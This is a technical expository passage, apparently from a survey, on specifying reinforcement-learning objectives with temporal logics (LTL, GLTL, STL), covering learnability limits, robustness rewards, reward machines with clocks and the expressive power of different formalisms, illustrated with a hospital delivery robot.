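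Alur and colleagues also considered changing the environment, as the schemes with an added sink do. Even with such changes, they found no way to turn reachability or safety into discounted rewards so that near-optimal policies for the reward are always near-optimal for the objective. This fits Yang and colleagues' theorem, because such a translation would let a designer use a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards to learn the formula.

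Average rewards work better because a small reward machine can translate reachability and safety exactly. However, no single machine can do this for GF b ("b is true infinitely often") in every environment. Any machine that separates traces where b is true at every step from those where it is never true also gives a lower average reward to traces where b is sufficiently rare, so it can encourage the same kind of gamble as a plain reward for each visit. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could work, and Le and colleagues later took this approach.

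### Knowing something about the environment

The lobby is hard because p can be arbitrarily small. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 10,000 pushes are plenty. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a related quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. This is the smallest number of steps after which, under every memoryless policy, a run has visited at least twice every state in the set where it settles, with probability at least 1 − ε. The first T steps therefore usually show which states the run will keep visiting forever. In the lobby, if p is one in a million and ε = 0.05, T is about 3 million.

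Their algorithm builds a model of the product as it explores. It treats any action that it has tried fewer than k times in a state as if it led straight to success. It then computes the best policy in this optimistic model, follows it for T steps, and updates the model. The optimism leads the agent to try actions it hasn't tried enough. The algorithm stops once the agent has tried every action at least k times in every state it can reach in T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the best, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the other quantities.

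These polynomials can be large. In one test, the agent had to keep returning to two cells of a small grid and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes, after which it could guarantee, with 90% probability, a policy within 0.3 of the best. Perez and colleagues only saw it return optimal policies, and they suspect that k is larger than necessary.

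A designer who doesn't know T can calculate an upper bound from the smallest transition probability, but this bound is extremely loose. If that probability is 0.2 in the grid example, the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. The guarantee also requires that no possible transition be less likely than the minimum the designer declares. If the declared minimum is 0.001 but the floor near the ward makes the robot slip once in 50,000 moves, the guarantee no longer applies, and the training data may not reveal the error.

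### Changing what the formula means

Other researchers keep the operators but make them less demanding. In GLTL, a variant of LTL that Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator expires at a random time. Yang and colleagues give the example of F with an expiry probability of 0.1. This formula is true if the agent reaches the goal before a geometrically distributed deadline that averages ten steps. An agent six steps from the goal would reach it in time with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, the same factor by which a discount of γ = 0.9 reduced the value of the six-move delivery. In the lobby with p at one in a million, a learner that picked the correct door would succeed with a probability of only about 0.00001, so one that picked the wrong door would still be close to optimal.

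The drawback of GLTL is that a formula no longer means what it appears to mean. If "always" in G¬w expires with probability 0.1 at each step, it has about a 0.5% chance of still being in force after 50 steps, so a robot that has stayed dry until then risks very little by driving into the puddle. A smaller expiry probability protects the floor for longer, but the right value depends on the size of the building and the length of the task. This brings back some of the dependence on the environment that Littman and colleagues wanted to avoid. Yang and colleagues left open whether GLTL objectives are PAC-learnable.

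Alur, Perez and co-workers studied learning for discounted LTL in 2023. Perez and colleagues mention both variants as a possible response to the impossibility result but warn that their semantics differ significantly from those of undiscounted LTL. Reward schemes that match LTL only in a limit raise a similar concern. Yang and colleagues conjecture that these schemes are PAC-learnable at any fixed parameter setting, but the guarantee would then apply to the relaxed objective, not the formula.

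### Weaker promises

A designer can also keep the formula and accept a weaker guarantee. In 2019, Ashok and co-workers published an algorithm for "eventually" formulas that runs for a given time, then reports a policy and the ε it can guarantee for that policy. In the worst case it reports ε = 1, a bound that every policy meets.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, bound the learner's losses during training. If the policy in episode k has satisfaction probability v_k and the best possible is v*, the regret after K episodes is

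R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

"Regret-free" means that the average regret per episode, R(K)/K, tends to 0 as the number of episodes K grows. In the algorithm, total regret still grows, in proportion to √K, so the average falls by a factor of ten when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold. The designer chooses the confidence level at which the bound holds, so training can stop once the average is small enough.

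The method's core algorithm aims to reach a goal while avoiding bad states. It keeps an interval of plausible values for each transition probability and follows the policy that would be best if the true values were the most favourable ones in those intervals. Each episode has a deadline, after which the robot returns to the start. For general LTL, the algorithm must first identify which transitions are possible, which requires a known lower bound on their probabilities, as in the PAC approach. In a grid world, the method converged in fewer episodes than a PAC algorithm from Perez's group.

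The resets are essential because the agent can never leave the "violated" state in a product with an automaton, whereas earlier regret-free algorithms assumed that it could get from any state to any other. Resetting a simulator is easy, but in a real hospital someone has to fetch the robot from the storeroom, and a failure that involved a patient may be impossible to undo.

Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free learner may produce bad policies infinitely often. For instance, a robot that chose the wrong door only in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have a regret of at most √K after K episodes, but it would never stop making the mistake.

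Their own algorithm for reachability rules this out. It halves its guess at the smallest transition probability at each stage, so the guess in stage k is 1/2ᵏ, and it uses the same number as both the tolerance and the failure probability. In the lobby with p at one in a million, the guess is first low enough at stage 20, and every stage from then on has a valid PAC guarantee. Later, the tolerance drops below the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance is optimal. With probability 1, only finitely many stages fail, as in Le and colleagues' method.

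In theory, this can take a very long time. For a six-cell corridor with two actions and all probabilities in tenths, the worst-case estimate of the gap is so small that the tolerance drops below it only at stage 116. On nine standard benchmarks, however, the algorithm typically settled on its final policy at stage 2. On the "dining philosophers" benchmark, its upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16, so it had found an optimal policy long before it could confirm that the policy was optimal. One benchmark is less informative than the others because its best achievable probability is 0, which makes every policy optimal.

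### Rare events and the discount factor

Discounted reward avoids the impossibility result, but it doesn't help the learner identify the correct door. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the ward, with γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, the correct door is worth about 0.0001 and the wrong one 0, so a learner that chooses at random is within 0.0001 of the best return. If the designer raises γ to 0.999999, the correct door is worth about 0.5, and the learner again needs on the order of a million pushes to find it. PAC bounds for discounted rewards account for this because they grow as γ approaches 1. Because the designer chooses γ, they know how large N has to be, but that choice also determines which rare events the learner may ignore.

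Ignoring them is often reasonable when the objective is "eventually reach the ward". At one push per second, the correct door takes 11 or 12 days to open on average, and by then the medicine is no longer needed. For such objectives, the theorem mostly reflects that late success satisfies an LTL formula just as well as early success.

For "never reach the storeroom", a penalty of 1 for entering the storeroom also makes a difference of only 0.0001 between the doors when γ = 0.99, but here the small difference can matter in practice. If a hospital group runs 1,000 such robots and they all push the wrong door, one gets trapped about every 17 minutes. A penalty of 10,000 would raise the difference to 1, enough to affect the learner's choice, but the learner would still have to see a door open before it could learn which one to avoid. Where one rare event does permanent harm, the theorem describes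 a real limit on learning from experience, and the designer needs other information, such as a reliable model of the doors.

Perez and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to average reward, so it isn't specific to logic. It also matters little for the neural-network learners in most of the experiments described so far, because they have no PAC guarantees even for ordinary rewards, and researchers judge them by testing. But a finite number of tests can't guarantee success either. The robot arm that succeeded in all 16 of its simulated runs could still have a failure rate of up to 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

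A finitary objective, such as "deliver within the hour and stay dry until the end of the shift", is often enough for a hospital. This objective is PAC-learnable, but the number of samples needed for the guarantee may be impractical. For an eight-hour shift with one step per second, the number of steps H is 28,800, and Yang and colleagues' sample bound contains the factor H⁴, or about 7 × 10¹⁷. A practical learner may need far fewer samples than this upper bound, but the bound would give the designer no PAC guarantee if training stopped earlier.

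## How can an objective say by when, and how well?

Plain LTL can set a deadline only by counting steps, so at one step per second, "deliver within the hour" takes 3,600 nested X operators. LTL also cannot directly require that the robot stay half a metre away from people. Someone first has to turn the distance into a true-or-false proposition, which treats passing a person at 51 centimetres the same as passing at three metres. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals, has both deadlines and distances built in.

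### Inequalities and time windows

STL replaces propositions with inequalities over measured quantities. If x is the robot's distance in metres from the nearest person, x ≥ 0.5 is a formula. The operators can also have time windows. F[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at some moment between t + a and t + b, and G[a,b] φ is true if φ holds throughout that period. The window moves with the time of evaluation, so G(alarm → F[0,30] exit) requires an exit within 30 seconds after every alarm. Without a window, the operators mean the same as in LTL.

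Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people and come within 1 m of the ward inside 10 seconds. If y is its distance from the ward, the objective is

G[0,10] (x ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,10] (y ≤ 1).

### Robustness

Robustness is a number that measures by what margin a run satisfies or violates a formula. For a single inequality it is the amount to spare: x − 0.5 for the first one above and 1 − y for the second. The rest follows recursively. These are the standard rules, as Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, set them out:

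| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ at t |
| φ ∧ ψ | min of the two |
| φ ∨ ψ | max of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | min of the robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | max of the robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | max, over times t′ in the window, of the smaller of: ψ at t′, and the min of φ from t to t′ |

"Always" is an "and" over time, so it takes the minimum, and "eventually" is an "or" over time, so it takes the maximum. Here is one run, sampled every two seconds:

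| Second | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people, x | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Distance from ward, y | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| x − 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 − y | −4.0 | −3.1 | −2.2 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The smallest value in the third row is 0.3, from the moment the robot passed someone at 0.8 m. The largest value in the fourth row is 0.4, from the end of the run. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of these, 0.3.

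The run satisfies the formula if the number is positive and violates it if the number is negative. Its size is the margin for error. If every distance in the table were wrong by less than 0.3 m, the run would still satisfy the formula. But this kind of robustness doesn't measure how early the robot arrives. A robot that got within 0.6 m of the ward after four seconds and stopped there would have the same margin of 0.4.

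Partway through a run, the final robustness isn't known. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses an existing method to compute an interval that contains it. After four seconds of the run above, the robot has already passed a person at 0.8 m, so the final robustness can't exceed 0.3. At worst, the robot will get no closer to the ward, which gives −2.2. The interval [−2.2, 0.3] narrows as the run continues. If its upper end drops below zero, the robot has already failed.

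### The toast-placing robot

A number that rises as the robot gets closer to success looks like a ready-made reward. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) were among the first to use such a number as a reward on a real robot. Their language, truncated LTL, applies to finite runs and makes time windows optional. They objected to mandatory windows because a designer who misjudges how long it takes to open a fridge door can make a feasible task impossible.

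In one experiment, a two-armed industrial robot called Baxter had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required it never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to keep its gripper closed until then, and to keep it open afterwards. One policy was trained on the formula's robustness, and the other on a hand-tuned weighted sum of the distance to the slot, the distance to the toaster and the gripper's position. Training ran for 80 rounds of ten attempts for each policy, with each attempt lasting about six seconds. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten test trials, while the other failed to learn the task because it never got the timing of the gripper right.

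Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues also removed the toaster during training and treated its place as a forbidden region, so the robot could learn to avoid the toaster without hitting it. In simulation, robustness did much better than a well-tuned handmade reward when an arm had to visit three goals in order, but the two did about equally well when the arm only had to reach one goal and avoid obstacles.

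Li and colleagues thought the nested minimums helped because they direct the learner to whatever currently limits its score. They also saw a risk when margins are on different scales. The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100 and the distances were on a different scale, so they had to rescale the gripper's margin by hand. The delivery robot has the same problem if someone records its distance from people in centimetres. The margins are then 30 for people and 0.4 for the ward, so the minimum is the ward's margin, although nothing about the run has changed.

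### Only the smallest margin counts

Suppose the robot passes people at 0.8 m as before but stops 0.2 m from the ward instead of 0.6 m. Its second margin doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, but its robustness is still 0.3, so a learner gets no credit for the improvement. Singh and Saha call this the shadowing problem. They note that it is common in walking robots, where the safety margins stay within a narrow range and so usually determine the minimum, however much progress the robot makes.

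The minimum is also not smooth. When the smaller margin overtakes the larger one, the score abruptly stops responding to the first and starts responding to the second, which makes learning by small adjustments harder. One common replacement is

−(1/β) · log(e^(−βρ₁) + … + e^(−βρₙ)),

where ρ₁, …, ρₙ are the margins. The smallest margin dominates the sum, and the larger β is, the closer the result is to the true minimum. Singh and Saha propose another:

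(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ)) / n.

Here δ is the gap between the largest and smallest margins, which is also smoothed, and erf is the Gaussian error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. So the score is the average margin minus a penalty for uneven margins, and μ controls the penalty. The table compares the two for β = 10 and μ = 0.3, using the exact gap for δ.

| Run | Margins | Minimum | Log-sum-exp | Singh and Saha |
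|---|---|---|---|---|
| the run above | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| stops closer to the ward | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| barely succeeds on both | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| passes a person at 0.4 m | −0.1 and 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.10 | 0.22 |

Log-sum-exp raises the score only slightly for stopping closer to the ward, and it scores a narrow success as a failure. Singh and Saha's version properly rewards stopping closer, but it also gives a positive score to a robot that came too close to someone, and ranks that run above one that narrowly kept both rules. It uses the same average in place of the minimum over time, so a single bad moment in a long run affects the score even less.

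Some defect of this kind is unavoidable. Singh and Saha cite a proof by Várnai and Dimarogonas that no version of "and" can be smooth, have the correct sign, and return ρ when all the margins equal ρ. Singh and Saha gave up the correct sign, and argue that a training reward doesn't need it. For example, if a formula is too strict for any policy to satisfy, an agent can still learn good behaviour while all its scores are negative.

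That argument works if the score is only shifted, because the ranking of runs then stays the same. But the ranking changes in the last row of the table, and a learner follows the ranking. Singh and Saha report that their version trained better controllers than the alternatives on simulated locomotion tasks. They measured safety with the original minimum, as anyone who trains on a smoothed score needs to do.

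### Registers that track minimums and maximums

Robustness covers a whole run, but a learner benefits from feedback at every step. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) provides this feedback with quantitative reward monitors. A monitor is a small machine whose registers each store one number. The labelling function now gives each proposition a value between 0 and 1, such as how close the robot is to the pharmacy. A register keeps the highest value so far for "eventually" and the lowest for "always". At every step, the agent's reward is the current value of the whole formula multiplied by a weight. If a safety formula is violated, the reward is zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run. The monitor's size grows linearly with the formula's, whereas an automaton's can grow much faster.

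In the corridor, let m be 1 at the pharmacy and fall by 0.2 with each cell of distance from it, and let d measure closeness to the ward in the same way. We can evaluate F(m ∧ F d) with two registers. The first, r, stores the highest m so far. The second stores the highest value so far of min(d, r), computed at each step from the current d and r.

| Cell | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
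| Highest m so far | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Current d | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The robot gets a reward at every step, but the shadowing problem recurs, so the reward stays at 0.6 all the way to the pharmacy and most of the way back. On the way out, the robot gets closer to the pharmacy but no closer to the ward than it was at the start.

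The order of the registers matters too. Adalat and Belardinelli's example is ¬a U (a ∧ F b), which requires a visit to a and then to b. As printed, their update combines the current value of a with the highest value of b so far, so an agent that visited b before a would also receive the full score.

The experiments compared these monitors with Boolean monitors, which give a reward only when a formula is true, and with the handmade rewards that came with 12 standard environments. The score was the average degree of task completion over all training episodes, so it reflects both how fast an agent learned and how good it became.

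| Environment | Handmade reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

Quantitative monitors beat Boolean ones in 11 of the 12 environments, all but Frozen Lake, though in several of the 11 the difference was about one percentage point or less. The quantitative monitors clearly beat the handmade rewards in only two environments, Mountain Car and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance is a poor guide in small grid worlds because it doesn't account for obstacles.

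The measure of success also somewhat favours the quantitative monitors. In the cart-pole task, for instance, task completion is the average of balance and closeness to the goal, the same two quantities that the quantitative monitor turns into rewards.

### Why deadlines need extra memory

These monitors have no time windows. Adding them is harder than adding margins because the agent must remember when something happened as well as whether it did. If the robot has 30 seconds to reach the exit after an alarm, an automaton state such as "alarm ringing, exit not reached" isn't enough, because a robot in that state could have 29 seconds left or only one.

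For the alarm, a single clock is enough, since a robot that meets the oldest deadline meets the later ones too. Other windows need more. Suppose the robot must check on a patient between 20 and 30 minutes after every dose:

G(dose → F[20,30] check).

If the patient gets doses at minutes 0, 4 and 12, a check at minute 25 comes 25, 21 and 13 minutes after the doses, so it counts for the first two but is too early for the third. The robot therefore has to remember all three times. When time is measured in real numbers, no fixed amount of memory is enough for every possible set of open deadlines.

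Adding the recent history to the learner's state would solve this, but it gets unwieldy when the windows are long. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) stores clocks instead. It translates the formula into an automaton that can split into copies, each with one clock. At every dose, one copy keeps watching for further doses while another sets its clock to zero and waits for the check. Both have to succeed. The paper's version of a reward machine adds all the copies' clock values and automaton states to the learner's state, which makes the reward Markovian again.

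The method accounts for margins by simulating measurement noise. In one example, the machine treats an agent 0.1 inside the edge of its target region as inside with probability 0.6 and outside with probability 0.4. Each copy of the machine carries a share of the total probability, and at every step the agent earns a reward proportional to the share in accepting states. An agent well inside the region keeps all of the probability in accepting states.

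Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots and control problems. The agent had to move to one side, then to the other, without ever going too far. In a second version, it also had to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to a side. They compared their agents with others whose reward was robustness and whose memory was either the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or a recurrent neural network. Without the deadline, their agents soon satisfied the formula in every test run, while the others came close in only one environment. With the deadline, the others did much worse, but the new method still reached optimal or nearly optimal success rates.

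Episodes lasted 500 steps, so the agents with 500 stored positions had the complete history. They still did badly, and missing information can't be the reason. Either they couldn't find the relevant part of the history within 400,000 training steps, or robustness was a poor reward for this task. The experiment doesn't show which, because the new method changed both the memory and the reward.

The guarantee is narrow. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. An agent gets that return only if it is in accepting states from the first step on, so one that still has to reach the ward always gets slightly less. A return below 1 is harder to interpret. Whenever the automaton splits, the copies share the probability equally, so the check after the first dose carries half of the total and the check after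 the tenth about a thousandth. Missing either check violates the formula, but the robot's incentive to be on time shrinks over a long shift.

The list can also hold only a fixed number of entries, 50 in the experiments. When it is full, the machine discards new deadlines, and the agent permanently loses the share of the reward tied to them.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use time windows more modestly. The designer draws a small reward machine by hand, and STL formulas over short stretches of the run trigger its transitions. In their cart-pole task, the cart has to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right, while keeping the pole up. It earns 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some agents learned to reach A and stay there. The remedy was a second machine that ends the episode when

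F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

is true, where x is the cart's position. This means that at some point between steps 100 and 200, the cart begins a stretch of 300 steps on the left. With this rule, all ten training runs ended with a return of about 3,000. Without it, some stayed around 800. The timed formula here isn't part of what the designer wants from the cart. It describes a way of getting stuck that the designer had noticed.

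### Splitting the objective into simpler values

Robustness doesn't fit ordinary value iteration, which adds up rewards, because a minimum or maximum over time isn't a sum. But it has update rules of its own. Let V(s) be the best robustness the robot can reach from state s, and let V⁺(s) be the highest value among the states it can move to next. If r is the margin for being at a target and q the margin for being safe, then:

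- for "eventually r", V(s) = max(r(s), V⁺(s))
- for "always q", V(s) = min(q(s), V⁺(s))
- for "q until r", V(s) = min(q(s), max(r(s), V⁺(s))), where q must also hold on arrival.

These are Bellman equations, which relate the value of a state to the values of its successors. They come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. Sharpless, So and colleagues proved in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (2026) that many longer formulas break down into a network of such equations.

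Solving the parts of a formula separately doesn't work. Suppose the wet floor lies between the robot and the ward. The robot can reach the ward, and it can stay dry, so both values are positive, but no single plan does both. The parts have to be solved in sequence, starting from the end. For the delivery formula F(m ∧ F d) ∧ G¬w, with m and d now standing for margins, there are three values:

| Value | What the robot does | Margin for the target |
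|---|---|---|
| V₃ | stays dry from now on | none |
| V₂ | stays dry until it reaches the ward | min(d, V₃) |
| V₁ | stays dry until it reaches the pharmacy | min(m, V₂) |

The value of reaching the pharmacy depends on how well the robot can still complete the delivery from there. This also handles the example of the two rooms with locking doors, because a blue square has a low value if the robot can't get from it to the red square. A patrol between a and b has two values, each of which uses the other in its target.

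For learning, Sharpless and colleagues add a discount factor γ. Without it, the robot can't tell from the value which way to go. If every margin in the corridor is 1 or −1, the discounted value of an errand that takes k moves is 2γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.9, the six-move delivery has a value of 0.06. A seven-move errand would have a value of −0.04, and the negative sign would wrongly indicate that the errand is impossible. With γ = 0.99, this error occurs only for errands of 69 moves or more.

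Sharpless and colleagues' algorithm learns all the values at once with one neural network and all the corresponding policies with another. In a simple simulated world, it reliably visited up to 128 targets in a fixed order while avoiding buildings. It did better than four alternatives, including one based on automata and one that used robustness directly as the reward. They also ran the learned policies on real drones and a four-legged robot, which herded other drones through a gap and made repeated deliveries. If the targets can be visited in any order, N targets require 2ᴺ − 1 values, so ten targets require 1,023, which is about the number of states an automaton needs.

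The decomposition has no time windows, so it doesn't help with deadlines. It also assumes that every action has a certain outcome. When outcomes are random, the equations become inequalities, and the proofs no longer cover, for example, a robot that may slip. Sharpless and colleagues point to evidence that similar methods still work in practice.

### Is a larger margin what the user wants?

Some margin is useful because sensors are imprecise and people move, so a robot that plans to pass at exactly 0.5 m will sometimes pass at 0.4 m. But maximising the margin is a different objective from satisfying the formula. Sharpless and colleagues mention an agent that reaches its target and then moves far away from everything, because that increases its safety margin. In the hospital, a robot that did this would make the delivery and then move to an empty corridor.

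Averaging over runs makes the difference more serious. Suppose one policy always achieves a margin of 0.3. Another achieves 1.0 in 60% of runs and bumps into someone in the other 40%, for a margin of −0.5. The second has the higher expected robustness, 0.4 against 0.3. Singh and Saha define the learning problem as maximising this average. Bozkurt and colleagues reject it because it can favour a policy that fails more often, and instead maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. Apart from the simulated noise, they use robustness only to compare the finished policies. When they removed the noise as well, success rates hardly changed, but the margins generally got smaller.

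That result suggests that margins can be a useful extra without being the objective. In their own experiments, Sharpless and colleagues mostly used margins with only two values, one for true and one for false. Their theory allows any margin function that is positive in the right places, so a designer can also cap the margin. If the nurse sees no benefit in more than a metre of distance, the margin for x ≥ 0.5 can be min(x − 0.5, 0.5), and the robot gains nothing by moving beyond that distance. If she wants to require at least a metre, she should write x ≥ 1.

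## What can temporal logic express that rewards cannot, and the reverse?

A formula is true or false of a whole run, while a reward function assigns a number to each transition. They can be compared through the preference among policies that each one determines. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction from linguistics and call this preference the meaning of a goal, with the formula or reward function as its syntax. If a designer doubles every reward, every policy keeps its rank, so the original and doubled reward functions have the same meaning.

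### Ranking policies

In a given environment, an objective ranks all policies, possibly with ties. An LTL formula ranks them by the probability that they satisfy it, a Markovian reward or a reward machine by expected discounted return, and a limit-average reward by long-run average reward per step. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) uses such rankings to compare 17 ways of specifying an objective.

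One formalism can express another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Subramani and colleagues determined whether this is true for each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself. They compared whole rankings because training often doesn't reach the best policy, and an objective is then more useful if it also ranks imperfect policies correctly.

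They found that LTL, reward machines and limit-average reward can each produce rankings that the others can't. Three hospital versions of their examples show the differences:

| Ranking | LTL | Reward machine | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a parked robot first, and all robots that risk the wet floor tied behind it | yes | no | yes |
| three patrols, ranked by how often they reach the ward | no | yes | yes |
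| two routes to the same charger, with one preferred | yes | yes | no |

The two routes differ only in a finite part of the run, so the limit average can't separate them, just as it wasn't affected by the single trip to the petrol station. The other two gaps don't come from a coarse labelling function, because Subramani and colleagues let formulas refer directly to the environment's transitions.

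### A ranking that jumps

Suppose the robot is parked in a dry bay. At each step, it drives onto the wet floor and gets stuck with probability α, and otherwise stays parked. The table compares the probability of satisfying G¬w with the expected return when the robot receives a penalty of 1 for entering the wet floor and γ = 0.99.

| α | Satisfaction probability | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
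| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| one in a million | 0 | −0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

For any α above 0, the robot is certain to drive onto the wet floor eventually. The formula therefore ranks the parked robot first and ties all the others. No discounted reward can produce this ranking, even with a reward machine. As α approaches 0, a robot becomes almost certain to stay parked for as many steps as matter under discounting, so its return approaches the parked robot's. If all the robots with α above 0 had the same return, the parked robot would therefore have it too. The same property of discounting lay behind the impossibility results on learning.

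This gap in expressive power isn't obviously an advantage for LTL. A hospital would much prefer a robot that slips once in a million steps to one that heads straight for the puddle, but G¬w doesn't distinguish between them.

The gap also depends on assuming a constant discount factor below 1 and a run that never ends. Without discounting, a penalty of 1 that ends the run gives an expected return of minus the probability of ever getting wet, which jumps exactly as the formula does. If the run has a fixed length, the probability of staying dry changes continuously with α. For example, over an eight-hour shift of 28,800 one-second steps, a robot with α at one in a million stays dry with probability 0.97.

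For a fixed horizon, a reward machine can express any LTL objective. It needs enough states to count the steps and track the formula, and it gives a single reward at the end if the formula is true. To cancel the discounting, the reward for the last of H moves has to be 1/γᴴ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99999, that is about 1.33 for the whole shift, but with γ = 0.99 it is around 10¹²⁶, which no learner could use. LTL can therefore express objectives that reward machines can't only for runs without a fixed end.

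### Fast, slow and failed deliveries

Suppose the robot has loaded the medicine and must choose one of three corridors. The first leads to the ward in four moves, the second in nine, and the third ends in a storeroom. Every move succeeds. A designer would probably want the fast delivery ranked above the slow one, and the slow one above no delivery.

A discounted reward of 1 for arriving ranks the fast delivery above the slow one and the slow one above failure. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.73, 0.43 and 0. No LTL formula can produce this ranking, because a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces one run, and a formula is either true or false of that run. F d is true of both the fast and slow deliveries, while "reach the ward within four moves" is false of both the slow delivery and the failure. Subramani and colleagues prove the general point with a single state and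 three actions, since two truth values can't separate three policies. Standard robustness has more than two values, but it measures the margin by which a formula is satisfied or violated, so it doesn't reward early arrival either.

Chance removes this limit. Suppose a lamp in the lobby is on at the start of half of all runs, and let h mean that it was on. The formula

(reach the ward within four moves) ∨ (h ∧ F d)

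is true with probability 1 for the fast delivery, ½ for the slow one and 0 for the failure. A lamp that is on more often would make the slow delivery count for more. The formula is a strange way to state a preference for speed, but it shows that LTL can grade outcomes when the environment supplies suitable random events.

### Only policies without memory

Subramani and colleagues rank only memoryless policies, because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them. This is a serious restriction for temporal objectives.

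In the corridor where a move left from cell 2 slips onto the wet floor with probability 0.1, a robot with memory can satisfy the delivery formula F(m ∧ F d) ∧ G¬w with probability 0.9 by delivering once and then staying away from cell 2. A memoryless robot has to choose its moves at random to visit both ends of the corridor, and it can't stop after the first delivery, so it keeps returning to cell 2 and moving left until it slips. Every memoryless policy therefore has a satisfaction probability of 0, whether it delivers or not. These policies are all tied under the formula, as they are under a reward of 0 everywhere. On this definition, a Markovian reward expresses the delivery formula perfectly in this corridor, but the comparison leaves out policies with memory, which are the ones a designer would write the formula for.

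The main negative results also hold when policies can have memory. If a formalism can't produce a particular ranking of the memoryless policies, it can't produce any ranking of all policies that orders the memoryless ones that way. So LTL, reward machines and limit-average reward still can't express all of one another's objectives.

Some positive results change when policies can have memory. One of the most expressive formalisms in the study ranks policies by the expected discounted number of times they make each transition. Among memoryless policies, it can reproduce any ranking that a reward machine produces. But two policies with memory can have the same expected discounted counts while making the transitions in a different order. The formalism must rank these policies equally, whereas a reward machine can rank them differently. Subramani and colleagues give only an incomplete table for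 policies with memory and leave the rest to future work.

### Sets of traces, and the even steps

Some comparisons describe LTL as more expressive than reward machines, but they consider only which sets of traces each can describe, not how each ranks policies. A reward machine that signals success by entering a "done" state must do so after finitely many steps, so it can recognise a completed delivery. It can't recognise that a robot has stayed in cell 3 for good, because the robot could still leave after any finite number of steps. LTL can describe both. This is compatible with the results of Subramani and colleagues, because a ranking of policies also depends on the numbers attached to the traces, and reward machines can use those numbers to make distinctions that LTL formulas can't.

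The claim needs a qualification even as a statement about sets of traces. Suppose the robot must send its position to a control room at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may send it or not at the odd steps. An automaton can check this with three states ("even", "odd" and "violated"). LTL can't express the requirement, as Wolper showed in the early 1980s.

The obvious formula, p ∧ G(p → XX p), is too strict. It requires a message at step 0 and another message two steps after each one, so a robot that sends one extra message at step 1 must also send one at every later odd step. Requiring silence at odd steps would avoid this, but the task allows messages then.

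Wolper's argument uses traces in which p is false at exactly one step. He proved that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all such traces where that step comes after step n. With n = 10, for example, the formula can't distinguish a trace where p is false at step 11, which is allowed, from one where p is false at step 12, which is not. Adding more X operators only moves the problem to later steps.

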